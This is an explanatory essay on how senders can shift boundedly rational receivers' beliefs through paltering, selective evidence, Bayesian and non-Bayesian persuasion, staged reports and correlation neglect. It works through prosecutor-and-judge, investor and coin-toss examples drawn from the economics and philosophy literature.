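# How boundedly rational agents can be manipulated through their beliefs

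## What it means to manipulate an agent through its beliefs

Manipulating an agent through its beliefs means changing what it does by changing what it thinks is true. The manipulator may lie, but often doesn't need to. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a recruiter who has interviewed ten people for a marketing job and found only one of them, Claire, suitable. When they negotiate her terms, he tells her that the job is in high demand, that more than 100 people sent in résumés, and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. These statements are all true, but Claire wrongly concludes that he has other good candidates to turn to if she asks for too much, which weakens her bargaining position. Psychologists call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression.

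How much the recruiter can influence Claire depends on how she uses what she hears. Probability theory gives the usual account of how she should use it.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent's credence before it takes in a piece of evidence is its prior, and its credence afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

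P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) the posterior, P(E | H) the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) the probability of the evidence overall, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

Suppose Claire's prior probability that the recruiter has a second candidate he would hire is 0.4. She assumes he is giving a plain account of the search, and she estimates that a plain account would sound this impressive 60% of the time if the second candidate exists and 20% of the time if not. The overall probability of hearing such an account is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, so her posterior is 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67. The account affects her posterior only through the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 60 / 20,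 or 3. If it were 1, her probability would stay at 0.4.

Suppose instead that the recruiter considers every true thing he could say and picks whatever sounds best. With 100 résumés in the drawer, he will find something, say, 90% of the time, whether or not a second candidate exists. The likelihood ratio is then 90 to 90, so Claire's credence should stay at 0.4. He says the same true words as before, but his selection rule has changed. A selection rule is the way a sender (here the recruiter) decides what to show, say or install in a receiver (here Claire). True evidence that a sender shows because it favours a particular conclusion is filtered evidence, and a receiver who reads it as a plain report uses the wrong likelihoods.

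### Bounded rationality

Much economic theory assumes an agent who would not make this kind of mistake. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described this "economic man" as having stable preferences, a nearly complete picture of his surroundings and the ability to calculate the best action. Simon found no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. In chess, one of his examples, the next sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By his rough estimate, a player who looks for a clearly won position and then checks whether a move leads there can choose a move after examining fewer than 100. Such a player accepts a satisfactory move instead of searching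 for the best one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, and it now covers many theories that drop the assumption of a perfect reasoner. Simon was writing about choice, but for beliefs it helps to distinguish three kinds of limit, because a sender exploits each one differently.

One is error in updating. The agent has the evidence and knows where it came from, but gives it the wrong weight. The agent may give too little weight to its prior (base-rate neglect) or treat several reports as independent when they all come from one origin (correlation neglect). The philosopher Bernhard Salow gives a more everyday example in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*. If someone prints the arguments for a claim in a clean bold font on good paper and the arguments against it in Comic Sans, a reader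 may become more inclined to believe the claim, even though the formatting doesn't change how well the evidence supports it.

Claire calculates correctly but from the wrong numbers, because she has not asked what else the recruiter might have said and why he chose to say this. Salow thinks people in general give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the habit, "what you see is all there is".

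The last limit is a lack of logical omniscience. Most formal models of judgement assume logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that this has an odd result: a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* also takes it as an empirical fact that no human can check a whole body of beliefs for consistency, so people can't remove every inconsistency in advance. An agent with these limits can learn something new from a proof, so whoever chooses which proofs it sees has some power over what it believes.

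A warning about the recruiter's motives would help Claire a good deal. It would do nothing for the reader swayed by a font.

### What an outsider can control

The recruiter controls which evidence the receiver gets. An outsider can instead influence how the receiver interprets the evidence. Some studies suggest that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon quotes a 10% fatality rate, though either figure implies the other. The outsider can also influence which inferences the receiver makes, by walking her through one line of argument and never raising another that starts from the same facts. Finally, the outsider might produce the belief directly. Philosophers who write about free will discuss an extreme version, in which brainwashing or direct engineering of the brain changes most of what a person thinks and wants.

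Lying, selecting and installing differ in what the receiver can check. If the recruiter told Claire that he would gladly offer the post to three other people, he would be lying, and she could in principle find out that there are no such people. He is selecting when he palters, which means misleading her with true statements, and also when she remarks that he must have many other qualified candidates and he says nothing. Checking his statements will not help her, because they are all true, so she has to ask about what he left out. Installing a belief leaves her even less to check, because she has only the conviction itself, with no statement or evidence to examine.

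### When influence counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about which of these methods count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, then classifies the proposed definitions. Some accounts treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Such pressure works mainly by making refusal unpleasant, so only the other accounts matter for manipulation through beliefs.

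Some philosophers prefer to say that manipulation subverts reason rather than bypasses it, because "bypassing" covers either too little or too much. Taken literally, it fits little besides subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, and it doesn't fit the recruiter, since Claire deliberates from start to finish. If it is stretched to cover every non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview becomes manipulation. In Massimo Renzo's version of the subversion view, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. This describes the recruiter well, because his method wouldn't work on a listener who drew no conclusion from 100 résumés. Accounts of this kind have difficulty saying which reasons count, for instance whether they are the reasons there really are or the reasons as the target sees them.

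Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) formalizes a similar idea in a logic for artificial agents, in which the manipulator deliberately uses the victim as an instrument and makes sure to conceal this from the victim. Definitions that require the influence to be hidden have trouble with guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target usually notices. They fit manipulation through beliefs better, because a target like Claire can hear everything the recruiter says without seeing how he chose what to say.

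In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says the most influential account of manipulation treats it as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it focuses on what matters less. Proponents disagree about which standard applies. Noggle's 1996 paper uses what the manipulator regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna uses what is actually faulty. Suppose a campaigner sincerely holds a false view and shows people only the facts that favour it. He manipulates them by Hanna's standard, but arguably not by Noggle's.

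Rational persuasion can be hard to distinguish from manipulation, because it consists in giving people reasons, and nobody can give all of them, so every persuader selects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that even purely informational measures might manipulate through the choice of information. Nutrition labels, for example, may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste. Defenders of such measures reply that some selection is unavoidable, as when a surgeon must mention either survival or death first. The entry answers that this does not justify every selection, just as Jones, who cannot help bumping into other passengers in a crowded subway car, is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door.

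I find no sharp border here in the literature, but a remark by Alan Strudler that the entry quotes gives a usable test.

Strudler describes manipulation as working through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". One test for manipulation is therefore to tell the receiver how the sender chose what to show, and see whether the receiver keeps the belief. Claire would give hers up, but someone whose belief rests on a sound proof would keep it, regardless of who chose the proof or why. The test is imperfect, since a framing effect may persist after someone has explained it, but it discloses the selection rule, which Claire also needs to know to update correctly.

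### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule puts a limit on what any sender can do to an agent who follows it. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, states the limit as a law: before the agent looks at the evidence, the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, must equal its prior. The derivation takes one line. Either E turns up or it does not, so

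P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

and the right-hand side is the average posterior. In Claire's case, taking the recruiter for a plain reporter, she gives a 0.36 chance to an impressive account, which would raise her credence to 0.67. She gives a 0.64 chance to a duller one, which would lower it to 0.25. The average is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, exactly where she started. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the same principle, notes that it governs the size of the movements as well as their direction, so that a small chance of strong evidence one way balances a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

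Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of the law with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In these trials, an evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison counted against her, and so did calm. This breaks the law because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life must be evidence against it. Someone who saw a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair, but Spee had seen enough trials to know both.

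Salow applies the same reasoning to people who try to steer their own beliefs. Suppose someone wants to believe that she is popular, and asks a loyal friend to tell her if she is and to say nothing if she is not. The plan fails because she will know that silence means she is unpopular. Reading only a creationist's book to collect evidence against evolution fails too. The reader already expects the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, so if they are less awkward than she expected, they count in its favour. Salow sets aside schemes that rely on forgetting, on one's own irrationality, or on actions that are themselves evidence about the question, and argues that otherwise nobody can knowingly bias her own inquiry.

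Salow's argument assumes that the agent can always tell what her evidence is. Some philosophers deny this, holding that a person looking at a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while a person fooled by a white wall under red light lacks such evidence and cannot tell that she lacks it. Salow replies that the friend could then paint a white wall red if the agent is popular and shine a red light on it if she is not. The agent could gain evidence that she is popular but never evidence that she is not. Salow takes the absurdity of this scheme as a reason to reject that view of evidence.

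The law holds for an average taken with the agent's own probabilities, so a teacher who already knows the answer can reasonably expect to move a pupil towards it. The law also doesn't constrain what the agent does at each posterior, and a sender can profit from her actions even though free information never lowers an ideal agent's own expected payoff. An ideal agent's likelihoods already allow for the sender's selection rule, so she cannot expect any scheme of his to push her in a known direction. A real agent may lose this protection by misweighing the evidence, misjudging the source, or failing to see what follows from things she already believes.

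The recruiter finds something impressive to say 90% of the time, and each time Claire raises her posterior to 0.67, as if she had heard a plain report. In the other 10% of cases, she lowers it to 0.25. Asked beforehand, she would expect her posterior to average 0.4, but the recruiter can work out that it will average 0.625, whether or not he has anyone else to hire.

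## A prosecutor who chooses the evidence for a perfect and an imperfect judge

The recruiter profited because Claire misjudged how he chose what to say. Suppose instead that the receiver knows the sender's exact selection rule and what he wants from her. Economists call this situation Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper of that name by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Their main example, of a prosecutor and a judge, is useful here because we can change only how the judge reasons and count the wrong verdicts.

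### The best investigation

The judge must convict or acquit. Her prior that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and 30% of the defendants she sees are guilty. She cares only about reaching the right verdict, so she convicts when her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent but convicts by assumption. Slightly stronger evidence would remove the tie.) The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run, and by law he must report the result, whatever it is. Each investigation is defined by two probabilities, both known to the judge: the chance of an incriminating result if the defendant is guilty, and the chance of one if he is innocent.

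The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor wins more convictions with a test that incriminates all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, or 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants out of every 100. After an incriminating result, the judge's credence that the defendant is guilty is 30/60, or 0.5, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of all defendants without any error in her reasoning, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to win convictions.

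The prosecutor cannot get the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Her posterior probabilities of guilt must average to her prior, 0.3, by conservation of expected evidence. She convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so if she convicts a share c of defendants, 0.5 × c can't exceed 0.3, and c can't exceed 0.6. When there are two verdicts and the sender always wants the same one, the highest rate at which the sender can get it is the prior divided by the cutoff.

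The judge gains nothing from the evidence. She reaches the right verdict on 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, or 70 out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

### Why a perfect judge cannot do worse

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, explains why her accuracy doesn't fall below 70%. It says that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action never lowers her own expected payoff by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Let a be an action, e a possible result, and EU expected payoff. Then

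Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over results and each maximum over actions. To see why, take the action that looks best before any evidence comes in. If she sticks to it whatever the result, her average payoff is exactly what it would have been without the evidence. She can also switch when a result makes another action look better, and by her own probabilities each switch is an improvement.

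For the judge, the right-hand side is 0.7, the chance that acquittal is correct. On the left-hand side, an incriminating result comes up 60% of the time and gives her a 0.5 chance of being right, while a clearing result comes up 40% of the time and makes her certain. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The two sides are equal because the prosecutor has weakened the incriminating result until conviction is only as good as acquittal, so the judge gains nothing by switching to conviction.

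The theorem concerns what the agent expects given her own beliefs. It applies to her actual verdicts only if her prior and her two probabilities for the test are accurate, as they are here. It also assumes that she sees the result, so it doesn't cover a prosecutor who could hide a result he disliked.

### A judge who neglects the base rate

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study what happens when the receiver makes mistakes in probabilistic inference. One of their examples is a judge with base-rate neglect, an error that several studies have found in real judges. The economist David Grether proposed a standard way to model it in 1980. Writing credences as odds, so that 0.3 becomes 3/7, the judge computes

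posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio

Setting α to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A smaller α moves the prior odds towards 1, as though she had started closer to fifty-fifty. Grether's full version also raises the likelihood ratio to a power β, to model people who read too much or too little into new evidence, but here β stays at 1.

When α is 0.5, the judge treats her prior odds as √(3/7), or about 0.65, instead of 0.43. The prosecutor again picks a test that always incriminates the guilty. If it incriminates a share x of the innocent, the likelihood ratio of an incriminating result is 1/x, and she convicts as long as 0.65/x is at least 1. He can therefore raise x to 0.65. She then convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 76%, of defendants. She convicts all the guilty but acquits only 35% of the innocent, so her verdicts are correct about 54% of the time.

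At power 0 (strictly a limiting case, since the rule requires a positive α) any prior odds count as 1. The prosecutor can then set x to 1, which means running a test that incriminates everyone. The result carries no information, and the judge convicts every defendant because of it. The same calculation for other powers gives:

| Power on the prior odds | Innocent defendants incriminated | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
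|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 87% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

At every power below 1, she would do better to ignore the prosecutor's report and acquit everyone. Good's theorem no longer applies to her, because it assumes that each switch to conviction is an improvement. At power 0.5, only 30 of the 76 people she convicts are guilty, or about 40%, but she thinks 50% are. Nobody has hidden anything from her, and telling her again how often the test incriminates innocent people wouldn't help, because she already knows the exact rate.

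### Distortion functions

The prosecutor can use the same method for many kinds of faulty judge. De Clippel and Zhang show that, for a large class of updating rules, the judge's belief depends only on what a perfect judge would have believed after seeing the same result. They call the function that converts the perfect judge's belief into the faulty judge's belief a distortion function. For the judge with power 0.5 and a prior of 0.3, it multiplies the perfect judge's posterior odds by about 1.53, so a posterior of 0.396 becomes a belief of 0.5. The prosecutor can then solve the original problem with a cutoff of 0.396 instead of 0.5, which again gives 0.3 / 0.396, or 76%.

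The general method can be shown on a graph with the perfect posterior on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 below the judge's cutoff and 1 from there on. A straight line from the origin to the top of that step gives the best conviction rate, which is the line's height at the prior. A distortion function only moves the step. For more complicated payoffs, the line is replaced by the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph, and economists call finding this curve concavification.

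An updating rule has a distortion function exactly when the belief after a result depends only on how likely that result is under each hypothesis relative to the others. The belief must stay the same if the result is renamed, if the other possible results change, or if the result becomes half as likely under every hypothesis. Base-rate neglect meets this condition, and so does a conservative judge who moves only part of the way from her prior to the perfect posterior. A Bayesian whose prior differs from the sender's also meets it, since to the sender she looks like someone who updates wrongly.

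The prosecutor does not always prefer a judge who makes mistakes to a perfect one. He would most like a judge so gullible that she adopts any belief he suggests, and least like one so stubborn that she never updates. Between these extremes there is no general ranking. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two updating rules can be ranked for the sender across all payoffs if their distortion functions are invertible, meaning that different perfect posteriors always lead to different beliefs. Bayes' rule is one of these rules.

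The judge with power 0.5 always has too high a credence in guilt, which helps a prosecutor and hampers a defence lawyer. Suppose another court, with the same prior of 0.3, acquits only when the credence in guilt is 0.2 or less, and the defence designs the investigation. For either judge, the best test clears all the innocent and as many of the guilty as it can while keeping her credence in guilt after a clear result at 0.2 or less. A perfect judge would then acquit 87.5% of defendants, while the judge who neglects the base rate would acquit about 81%.

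### Stubbornness as a defence

In the first row of the table, the judge gives her prior too much weight, yet she is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfect judge. Her mistake helps her because the prosecutor has to offer her better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar in a market. When a firm designs the information about its product, a customer biased against the product may do better on average because of that bias.

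Stubbornness makes the judge less accurate when nobody is designing the evidence against her. Suppose a laboratory with no stake in the case offers a test that incriminates all of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. A perfect judge convicts whenever the test incriminates the defendant, and is right 79% of the time. The judge with power 2 finds the result too weak and acquits everyone, so she is still right only 70% of the time.

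Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, prove a guarantee for one kind of stubborn receiver, whose belief is a fixed mixture of her prior and the perfect posterior:

belief = (1 − w) × prior + w × perfect posterior

They show that, whatever single-message scheme the sender designs, the receiver's expected payoff is at least what it would have been with no message. This holds for the judge because her belief always lies between her prior and the perfect posterior. If her prior is below 0.5 and her belief reaches 0.5, the perfect posterior must be at least 0.5, so she convicts only when a perfect judge would. If she puts weight w = 0.5 on the perfect posterior and her prior is 0.3, the prosecutor needs a perfect posterior of 0.7 and can win convictions in at most 43% of cases. If w is below 2/7, even proof of guilt won't get a conviction. A judge who neglects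 the base rate isn't protected in this way, because her belief can overshoot the perfect posterior.

The guarantee compares a message with no message. It does not ensure that a more informative message is better than a less informative one. Azrieli and Das (2026) note in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that for every departure from Bayes' rule in de Clippel and Zhang's class, this stronger guarantee fails in some decision problem.

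So far the prosecutor has known exactly how his judge errs, but Pan and colleagues show that a sender who doesn't know a receiver's bias can learn it from her decisions if he deals with her many times. Their example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud without knowing how far each merchant discounts the warnings. If the evidence in a warning is stronger than necessary, the sender loses only a little, by sending the warning less often than he could have. If the evidence is too weak, the merchant ignores it and the sender loses everything in that round. He therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps. His total loss, compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start, grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no strategy can improve on that rate.

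It also doesn't help the receiver much if the sender is unaware of her bias. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a receiver with w = 0.2 gets a payoff of 1/3 from a sender who knows her bias and 0 from one who thinks she is a perfect Bayesian. When w = 1/3, she does slightly better with the mistaken sender, getting 0.3 instead of 0.25.

A judge may also form the right belief but make a mistake when acting on it. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) models a receiver who chooses partly at random and errs less when more is at stake. The test that gets a perfect judge to convict 60% of the time works badly on this judge. An incriminating result makes the two verdicts equally attractive to her, so she convicts only half the time when she sees one. The prosecutor has to make his evidence more decisive. When the sender wants the same action whatever the truth, Feng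 and colleagues find that his best scheme reveals less to a more rational receiver.

### Evidence in stages

A prosecutor gains nothing by splitting up his evidence for a perfect judge, because for any series of tests there is a single test that leads her to the same posteriors with the same probabilities. But a judge who gives her prior the wrong weight repeats the mistake each time she updates, and the prosecutor can exploit this by splitting up the evidence.

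*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) proves that the prosecutor in this courtroom can convict more defendants with two reports than with one if the judge neglects the base rate. The first report can even be empty. A judge with power 0.5 still moves from 0.3 to about 0.40 after an empty report, because she discounts her prior. She then takes 0.40 as her prior for the second report and discounts it again. The prosecutor can now convict 87% of all defendants, compared with 76% with one report, by incriminating 81% of the innocent. With more empty reports, he could bring the conviction rate as close to 100% as he liked. This assumes that she updates on each empty report, which a real judge might well not do.

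If the judge gives her prior its proper weight or more, the prosecutor gains nothing from a second step. Kobayashi traces the general pattern to a property called divisibility. An updating rule is divisible if the agent reaches the same belief whether she takes in several pieces of evidence together or one at a time. Under mild conditions, the divisible rules are exactly those for which timing never matters to any sender. A judge who only exaggerates the strength of new evidence, with α at 1 and β above 1, has a divisible rule, so her error is the same whether she sees the evidence all at once or in steps.

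The conservative judge is harder to manipulate than a perfect judge with a single message, but she is more vulnerable to a sequence of messages. In Azrieli and Das's example, her prior credence in guilt is 0.25, she convicts at 0.5, and each test moves her halfway from her current credence to the Bayesian posterior. With a single test, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 1/3 of cases, compared with 1/2 before a perfect judge. That test clears only innocent defendants, so a perfect judge who saw a clearing result would never reconsider. The conservative judge's credence drops only to 0.125. Although the prosecutor now knows the defendant is innocent, he can order another test and hope for a false alarm. A test that always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates 1 in 49 innocent defendants is just strong enough to raise her credence from 0.125 to 0.5. It increases the conviction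 rate from 33.3% to 34.7%, and every additional conviction is of an innocent person. Further tests increase the rate again.

Azrieli and Das also show that there is a limit to how far the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's credence in guilt cannot rise on average, however long the series of tests. It starts at 0.25, so it can reach 0.5 in at most half of these cases. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the overall conviction rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

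The prosecutor's extra convictions come from errors in a test, but a sender can gain from staging even if every message is conclusive and true. In another of Azrieli and Das's examples, the sender's payoff rises with the receiver's belief that some state of affairs is good. Her belief starts at 0.5, and each proof again moves it only halfway to certainty. The sender first proves whether the state is good or bad. If it is bad, he stops, and her belief stays at 0.25. If it is good, he proves it a second time, and her belief goes from 0.75 to 0.875. Her belief averages 0.5625 instead of 0.5 because he repeats only good news.

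### Two copies of the same report

Repetition can also mislead a judge who handles any single report perfectly. With the prior of 0.3 again, suppose the prosecutor runs one test and has two experts present the result separately. If the judge treats their reports as independent, she squares the likelihood ratio. The test now has to satisfy (3/7) × (1/x)² ≥ 1, so x can be as high as 0.65, and convictions reach 76%. The second report raises the conviction rate exactly as much as base-rate neglect at power 0.5 does. With ten reports of the same result, the rate would reach 94%.

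This is correlation neglect. No distortion function can describe it, because her belief depends both on how likely the whole set is under each hypothesis and on how the sender has divided the evidence among the reports.

Copies push a receiver in one direction, but Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a sender with enough reports can steer her towards any belief he chooses in each possible state of the world. As the number of reports grows, he can bring her as close as he likes to the chosen belief in every state, with a probability that approaches 1. For example, he could make her almost certain of the opposite of the truth, whatever the truth is.

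In their illustration, recast here as an investment, the sender just wants the receiver to be wrong. A share will either rise or fall, and an investor thinks the two equally likely. She buys if her credence in a rise is at least 2/3, sells if it is at most 1/3, and otherwise does nothing. The sender wants her to buy before a fall and sell before a rise.

With one report he succeeds 1/3 of the time. She buys only if the report is at least twice as likely before a rise, when it is correct, as before a fall, when it misleads her. His best report is therefore right 2/3 of the time.

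Correlated copies let him use weaker reports. Suppose he sends her two identical reports, each right only 58.6% of the time. If she believes they are independent, she calculates a combined likelihood ratio of 2, which is enough to make her buy or sell. She is then wrong 41.4% of the time. Levy and colleagues call this effect amplification. However many copies he uses, he can't make her wrong more than half the time, because any report that favours a rise must come up more often before a rise than before a fall.

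To do better he needs reports that disagree in a planned way. Take three reports, each right 2/3 of the time, and correlate them as follows:

| | Three say "rise" | Two say "rise", one "fall" | One says "rise", two "fall" | Three say "fall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the share will rise | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability if the share will fall | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Her credence in a rise if she assumes independence | 8/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
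| What she does | buys | buys | sells | sells |

Each report on its own is as reliable as she thinks. Before a rise, a given report says "rise" in all the unanimous cases and in a third of the split ones, assuming each of the three is equally likely to be the odd one out. It is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. When two reports say "fall" and one says "rise", she cancels the "rise" against one "fall" and follows the other, which takes her credence in a rise to 1/3. She sells and the share rises, and because half the cases are split, she is wrong half the time.

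Each report has to be right 2/3 of the time overall, so the sender can have two of the three mislead her half the time only if all three are correct the other half. Levy and colleagues describe this as negative correlation, because in the split cases a report on one side comes with reports on the other.

An investor who knew how the three reports were related could always predict what the share would do. When all three agree, they are right, and when they split, the minority is right. Half the time, the same reports mislead an investor who doesn't know this.

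With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the sender succeeds 2/3 of the time. Before a rise, all ten say "rise" in a third of cases, and exactly four say it in the rest. When only four say "rise", her credence in a rise falls to about 0.31, which is low enough for her to sell. With more reports, the accuracy of each can be closer to 50%. A small majority of such reports still persuades her, because she multiplies the evidence of all of them, and the sender needs fewer unanimous cases to keep each report as accurate as she expects. With 10,000 reports that are each right 51% of the time, he needs unanimity in only about 2% of cases. In the other 98%, it is enough to mislead her that 4,991 reports say "rise" and 5,009 don't.

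### How far real receivers resemble this one

Levy and colleagues describe their model as a worst case. The sender can commit in advance to the entire joint pattern of reports, as the prosecutor commits to his test, and he may have a very large number of them. The investor knows how accurate each report is on its own but perceives no correlation between them. They point out that a different error, starting from the wrong prior, doesn't allow full manipulation in a similar example.

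Experiments partly support the assumption about the investor. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from the reports of several computers, each with its own noisy signal. In one condition, participants saw four independent signals. In the other, they saw the first computer's signal and three reports that each averaged that signal with another computer's. They knew how the averaging worked, so they could have undone it.

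Suppose the four signals are 140, 90, 100 and 70. The best estimate is their average, 100. A participant in the second condition sees 140, 115, 120 and 105. If she averages these as though they were independent, she gets 120, because the first computer's signal has 5/8 of the weight when it should have 1/4. Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants gave the first signal too much weight in this way, but people differed a good deal and some corrected for the overlap.

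That variation matters for a sender who faces a mixed audience. Copying a weak report does him little harm with people who notice the copying, since they count the report only once. The three-report scheme is riskier, because anyone who works out the pattern learns the truth every time.

The investor's best defence is to find out how the reports depend on one another, but a sender has every reason to hide this from her. A cruder defence, which she can use without knowing it, is to work out what she would believe after each report alone and take the average. De Clippel and Zhang discuss this rule as another departure from Bayes' rule. Copies then have no effect on her. In the three-report scheme, the split that used to make her sell now leaves her belief at 4/9, so she does nothing, and she still buys or sells correctly when all three reports agree. But she learns too little from reports that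 are independent. If ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time, all said that the share would rise, she ought to be 98% sure, but averaging leaves her only 60% sure, and she doesn't buy.

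## A seller who says only true things

The prosecutor had to report whatever his investigation found. Most sellers have no such duty, so they can look at all the evidence and mention only the part that helps them. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Someone has hired a "clever arguer" to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The buyer can't inspect the box herself. The law forbids the arguer to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have than empty ones. If the box has enough features to choose from, he can keep mentioning favorable ones until she believes it holds a diamond, whether or not it does.

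Each fact is genuine evidence, and she ought to use all the evidence she has. Yudkowsky argues that she need not give in, because her evidence also includes the fact that a man with a box to sell chose to mention the stamp. Like Claire with the recruiter, she should ask how likely he was to say this if the box contains a diamond, and how likely if it doesn't.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Her best choice now depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though she sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, she should switch to door 3, which wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when she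 has picked the door with the money, she should stay with door 1.

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, applies this to the arguer's conclusion. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of the page before he looks for reasons to put above it. He would have written the same sentence if the box were empty, so the buyer learns nothing from it and can learn only from how good a case he managed to make.

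### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both biases are equally likely. A sender wants the listener to believe the coin favours tails. He tosses it ten times, gets six heads and four tails, and tells her only about the four tails.

A naive listener treats this as a plain report of four tosses. A tail is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, as likely from the heads-favouring coin as from the other, so four tails have a likelihood ratio of (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2. Her credence in the heads-favouring coin falls from 50% to about 16%. A listener who knows he made ten tosses and reported every tail can work out that the other six were heads. The likelihood ratio for all ten tosses is (2/3)⁴ × (3/2)⁶ = 2.25, so her credence rises to about 69%.

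She has to know the exact rule to get there, because the same words can justify very different conclusions. Suppose that in each case the sender says "I got four tails":

| What the sender does | Correct credence in the heads-favouring coin |
|---|---|
| Tosses four times and reports every result | 16% |
| Tosses ten times and mentions four tails if he has at least four | 40% |
| Keeps tossing until he has four tails | 50% |
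| Tosses ten times and reports every tail | 69% |

The second rule is like an advertisement with room for only four selling points. Under this rule, a report of four tails is weak evidence for the tails-favouring coin, because that coin produces at least four tails 95% of the time and the other coin does so 62% of the time. Under the third rule, the sender eventually gets his four tails with either coin, so his report is not evidence for either one.

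The listener also learns from when he stops talking. Suppose he lists his tails one at a time and she knows he will mention all of them. After the fourth, she knows there were at least four, so her credence in the heads-favouring coin is 40%. If he then says he has finished, she knows there were exactly four, and her credence rises to 69%. Similarly, a seller's list of only good points can count against him if it is shorter than she would expect for a good product.

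Doing this calculation in real life requires working out what the sender would have said in every other situation, which no computer can do for some selection rules.

Yudkowsky warns listeners against ignoring anyone who selects his evidence, because doing so gives a listener an excuse to reject whatever she dislikes. Suppose a friend who supports the heads-favouring coin has already told her about the six heads, and she has taken them at face value, which puts her at 92%. The sender now tells her about the four tails. If she dismisses them because he is biased, she stays at 92%, although the ten tosses together support only 69%. She should count the tails in full, because they are new to her and are all the tails there were.

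In court, the prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present the evidence that helps their side, so between them the court should hear all of it. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but many real questions have more.

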